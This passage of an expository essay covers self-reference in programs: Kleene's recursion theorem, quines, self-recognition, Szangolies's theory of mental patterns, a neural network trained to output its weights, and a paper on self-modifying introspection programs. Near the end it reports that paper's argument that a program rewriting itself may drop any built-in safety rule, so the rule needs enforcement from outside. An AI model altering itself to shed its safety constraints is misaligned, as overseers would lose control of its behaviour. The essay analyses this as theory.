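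The program that prints 1 if someone types its exact text, and 0 otherwise, needs self-reference to obtain the text and branching to act on the comparison. But Royer's result is about what programmers can build in a programming system that has a method for constructing self-referential programs, which is different from what any one of those programs knows.

### Having a text and understanding it

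The 130-character program that adds its own length to its input has its complete text but only counts the characters, and it would get the same count from any other 130 characters. Similarly, someone who has memorised a recipe in a language they don't speak can recite every word but can't tell you whether the dish contains nuts.

A program can do more than reproduce its own text if it includes a way of analysing programs. Suppose we have an analyser that reads a program's text and finds some of the lines that can never run. Kleene's theorem then provides a program that applies this analysis to its own text, and the same is true for any other analyser. The theorem therefore turns a way of analysing programs into a way for a program to analyse itself, but somebody has to supply the analyser.

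A program with its own complete text and unlimited time can still fail to find a proof of a simple fact about itself. In Fenner's short proof of Gödel's incompleteness theorem, a program obtains its own text and searches through all the proofs in some formal system of mathematics. It stops only if it finds a proof that it will run forever. If it found one, it would stop, and the system would have proved something false. So if the system proves only truths, the program runs forever and the system can't prove that it does. We can conclude that the program runs forever because we assumed that the system proves only truths, which a system of this kind can't prove about itself.

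### Recognising a text as one's own

One of Fenner's exercises is to write a program, here called Recogniser, that reads a file and prints "That's me!" if the file matches the program's own source code and "Nope, not me" otherwise.

Suppose a second program, Impostor, compares the file with a stored quotation of Recogniser's text instead of generating its own. Given Recogniser's text, both programs print "That's me!", but only Recogniser's output is true. Both compare the file with a string in memory, and neither checks whether that string is its own text. If we run Recogniser on two laptops, both copies print "That's me!" for the same text, and neither copy could determine from the text which laptop it is on.

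People can also have information about themselves without realising it. You might read a medical file with the name missing and learn everything in it before you notice that it is yours. Noticing affects what you do, since you might then make an appointment. Perlis, in *Consciousness as Self-Function*, argues that consciousness helps an agent notice its errors and correct them as its own. This requires the agent to have a robust concept of itself within its model of the world, and to be able to see that model as part of itself.

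Kleene's theorem can supply some of this. Suppose the task is to search a text for a routine known to be faulty and avoid that routine for the rest of the run. The theorem gives a program that changes its behaviour because of what it finds in its own text. If Impostor followed the same instructions, it would change its behaviour because of a fault in Recogniser. The programmer set up the connection between text and behaviour in both cases, but did so correctly only in the first.

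To discover its connection to the text for itself, a program would need a test. It could edit one line of the text, restart from the edited file and see whether its own output changed, as someone might wave at a distant mirror to check whether the figure in it is their reflection. A programmer could write such a test, but the theorem doesn't require one. So Fenner's reply answers those who think machines can't refer to themselves, but not those who use "self-aware" to mean taking a description as a description of oneself.

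### Low-level code and high-level facts

Case's qualification "low-level" is important. A chess program might defend badly in endgames without any of its 50,000 lines stating this. We could discover it by watching the program play, or perhaps by a long analysis of the code. Similarly, a complete wiring diagram of your brain might contain everything needed to work out whether you are a jealous person, but you wouldn't learn the answer just by having the diagram.

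Rice's theorem rules out a general method for getting such facts from a program's text. Fenner uses the recursion theorem to prove another limit. Call a program minimal if no shorter program computes the same thing. Fenner shows that no program can list infinitely many minimal programs. If one could, we could write a program that works out its own length, say 500 characters, runs through the list until it reaches a longer program, and does whatever that program does. The longer program would then not be minimal, because our 500-character program does the same thing. It follows that no program can turn every program into its shortest equivalent. Although a program can easily find its own length, no general method can determine whether it is minimal.

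These limits apply to general methods, and many particular facts are still easy to find. People also know a good deal about themselves, such as that they prefer tea to coffee, without knowing anything about their neurons. A complete self-description is therefore neither sufficient nor necessary for most of what we call self-knowledge. Case's word "perfect" applies only to the completeness of the text.

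### The inner observer

A related regress arises in theories of how thoughts can be about things. Suppose that seeing an apple puts a picture of it in your mind. A picture is useful only to someone who can interpret it, so there seems to be an observer inside you looking at the picture. If that observer also relies on inner pictures, there must be another observer inside the first, and so on. Making the picture its own observer starts another regress if the picture must represent everything about itself, because it would then have to represent the fact that it represents itself, and so on.

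Jochen Szangolies compares this problem to preformationism, the old theory that living things grow from tiny, complete versions of themselves. For the tiny version to have offspring, it must contain an even tinier one, and so on. Von Neumann's self-reproducing machine avoids this regress by using its plan both as instructions and as something to copy. Szangolies proposes that some patterns of brain activity do the same.

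The argument assumes that a pattern's meaning to another pattern is what it makes that other pattern do. If pattern A makes pattern B build pattern C, A means C to B. A self-reproducing pattern makes itself build a copy of itself, so it means itself to itself, and nobody else has to interpret it. Sensory input can then alter its plan, just as von Neumann's plan can include an extra device. When you see an apple, the altered plan produces a new pattern. That pattern might make you reach for the apple, and so be about something outside itself.

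Conscious Entities' *Jochen's Intentional Automata* (2016), a review of an early version, calls this a "novel and very promising solution to the regress". Its main objection is that the theory doesn't settle what a pattern is about. It mentions the philosopher Quine's argument that the evidence always leaves several possible meanings for an unknown word. Szangolies agrees in his replies that this is a problem. Making applesauce requires both an apple and a working stove, so the action alone doesn't show that the pattern is about the apple. The pattern's cause doesn't show this either, because an oddly shaped pear might trigger it.

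Szangolies suggests combining the two tests. Ideally, this rules out the pear, which can trigger the pattern but is no use for applesauce, and the stove, which is needed for applesauce but doesn't trigger the pattern, leaving only the apple. But "apple" and "fresh apple" both seem to pass, since a fresh apple triggers the pattern and you need one to make the sauce. If the pattern means "fresh apple", then someone who sees a rotten apple and thinks "apple" has made a mistake, but that doesn't seem to be a mistake.

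A later version of the theory also brings back a regress. In it, a pattern builds a successor only if it can prove that the successor's actions will serve its goal or at least do no harm, so it has to trust the successor's proofs. The logician Martin Löb showed that a consistent proof system can't prove in general that whatever it proves is true. A pattern would therefore need a stronger proof system than its successor's, and its own parent would need a still stronger one, without end. Szangolies's answer is that patterns also have intrinsic properties, which no formal description can capture and which we know as conscious experience. Von Neumann's plan solves only the problem of who reads the plan, and Szangolies's answer is a separate theory of consciousness that may or may not be right.

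If Szangolies is right, brains should contain processes equivalent to von Neumann's machine. One suggestion is to look for them in neural networks, including artificial networks trained to reproduce themselves.

### A network trained to output its own weights

In *Neural Network Quine*, Chang and Lipson (2018) built a neural network to output all of its own weights, because a network's behaviour depends largely on them.

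The obvious design, a network that outputs all its weights at once, fails because the last layer alone has more weights than outputs. If that layer has 100 inputs and 10 outputs, it has 1,000 weights, but the network can output only 10 numbers at a time. In general, A inputs and B outputs need AB weights, which is more than B whenever A is greater than 1. Adding outputs doesn't help, because each new output adds at least one weight.

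Chang and Lipson therefore numbered the weights and had the network output the value of one weight at a time. The input was a row with one place for each weight, with a 1 in the chosen place and 0s elsewhere. They couldn't use the weight's number itself as the input, because a network gives similar outputs for similar inputs, and neighbouring weights, such as 5,000 and 5,001, may be very different.

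But this creates the same problem at the other end of the network. The network had 20,100 weights, so the input row had 20,100 places. Connecting each place to 100 units takes about two million more numbers. If the network also had to output these numbers, the input row would need two million places and 200 million connections, and so on. Chang and Lipson stopped the series by choosing the connection numbers at random, keeping them fixed and not requiring the network to output them. The network's self-description therefore leaves out about a hundred times as many numbers as it covers, although a short recipe could generate them.

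To measure success, they squared the difference between each weight and the network's output for it, then added up the squares. A perfect quine would score 0. This table shows the total and the typical error per weight:

| Stage | Total | Typical error |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 90.16 | 0.067 |
| After 100 rounds of ordinary training | 32.10 | 0.040 |
| After 10 rounds of training and "regeneration" | 0.86 | 0.0065 |

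In regeneration, Chang and Lipson replaced every weight with the network's own prediction of it. They alternated this with ordinary training. Regeneration alone quickly shrank the weights to zero. A network whose weights are all zero always outputs zero, so it is a perfect but trivial quine, like the empty file that prints nothing.

This makes the low score hard to interpret. If every weight and every prediction shrank to a tenth of its size, the total would fall from 90.16 to 0.90, but the predictions would be no more accurate relative to the weights. Chang and Lipson think their best network is not trivial, because its weights are about as large as those of an ordinary network. The size of the errors relative to the weights would be a better measure than the total.

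They also trained a version to recognise handwritten digits. It got 90.41 per cent of the test images right, compared with 96.33 per cent for an identical network trained only on that task. As it specialised in recognising digits, it got worse at reproducing its weights.

*Self-Replicating Neural Programs* (2021) objects that such networks don't really replicate themselves, because they depend on outside machinery for training and copying. Something has to query the network for each of its 20,100 weights and put the answers into a new network. A Python quine also needs an interpreter, but it prints its whole text without a separate query for each character.

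Chang and Lipson's network gives little support for their suggestion that self-replication involves "a degree of introspection and self-awareness". The network can output an approximate value for weight 5,000, but a printed list could also provide one, and neither shows what the weight does.

### Introspection programs and language models

*Self-Referential Introspection in Large Language Models* (Zhang, Yuan and Zhang, 2026) applies the recursion theorem to the neural networks behind chatbots, to find out when such a system could keep improving itself without human help. The paper starts from an "introspection program", which simulates its own text for at most T steps. Rerun, which simulated its own first million steps, is an example.

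They add an evaluator, V, which assesses the record of the simulation, and a modifier, M, which uses the result to write a new version of the text. For example, if the record shows that the program spends most of its time sorting a list that is already in order, the modifier could remove the sorting. The new version then runs and repeats the process.

Writing g(x) for the new version of a text x, Zhang and colleagues use Rogers's form of the theorem to obtain a program ω with

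ω(y) = g(ω)(y).

Taken literally, this means that ω already computes the same function as its new version, so the change improves nothing if we judge programs by what they compute. The idea still works, but the equation needs correcting. The definition in the paper's appendix requires a program that *outputs* its new version, and Kleene's form provides one. If we let Q(x, y) = g(x), the theorem gives a program e with e(y) = g(e).

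The paper's main claims rest on different kinds of support:

| Claim | Support |
|---|---|
| Programs can simulate, evaluate and rewrite their own text | Proof, using Kleene's form |
| Such a program can turn into any other program | Proof, but only if we can choose V and M |
| A self-contained program that can make any chosen edit to itself must generate its own description | Proof |
| No program can always tell whether a change is an improvement | Proof, from Rice's theorem |
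| Only systems with this structure can keep rewriting themselves | Conjecture |
| Current language models have only partial access to themselves | Other researchers' experiments, and arguments about how the models work |

The second claim needs its condition because a program whose modifier always returns the text unchanged never becomes anything else. The proof leaves out this case by substituting a modifier that works through every possible text. Zhang and colleagues argue that no safety rule written into such a program is guaranteed to last, so something outside the program has to enforce it. This conclusion needs the same condition, because although the structure alone doesn't protect the rule, a particular program may have a modifier that never changes it.

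The proof of the third claim uses the edit that changes nothing. To output the result of that edit, the program has to output its whole text. A finite text can't contain a complete copy of itself as a proper part, so the program must generate the copy. "Self-contained" excludes programs that get their text from outside, for example by reading their own file.

Zhang and colleagues reviewed studies of whether language models can describe their abilities, predict their behaviour, find their errors and improve themselves. They concluded that current models have only "quasi-introspection", meaning partial and unreliable self-knowledge. The studies' results conflict on whether a model has any special access to itself. Binder and colleagues found that a model predicted its own behaviour better than a second model trained on examples of that behaviour. Song and colleagues found that the 21 models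 they tested predicted their own judgements of grammar no better than those of similar models.

These experiments test self-knowledge in the ordinary sense, and they can't show whether a system has a complete description of itself. The 24-character program correctly gave its own length without having its text. A quine has its complete text but can't answer questions about it. Likewise, a model could do well on these tests without access to its weights, or do badly even with that access.

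Zhang and colleagues' argument about the weights is therefore mostly about how engineers build the models. They see no established evidence that deployed language models can read or change their own weights while running. They add that the weights would not fit into the amount of text a model can process at once, and that a network can describe its weights only approximately because they are numbers rather than symbols. The size of the weights is not decisive, because a system can examine itself one piece at a time, as Laing's machine did. The problem of approximation applies to networks like Chang and Lipson's, which have to produce each weight by calculation. But a computer stores every weight as a finite string of digits, so we could put all the weights into an ordinary program with the instructions for running the model, and Kleene's construction would give a program that prints the whole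 thing exactly.

Zhang and colleagues accept that their conclusion about current models doesn't follow from Kleene's theorem alone. Even if a model could read all of its billions of weights from a file, it would still have to work out what they do to find out why it had given a wrong answer.
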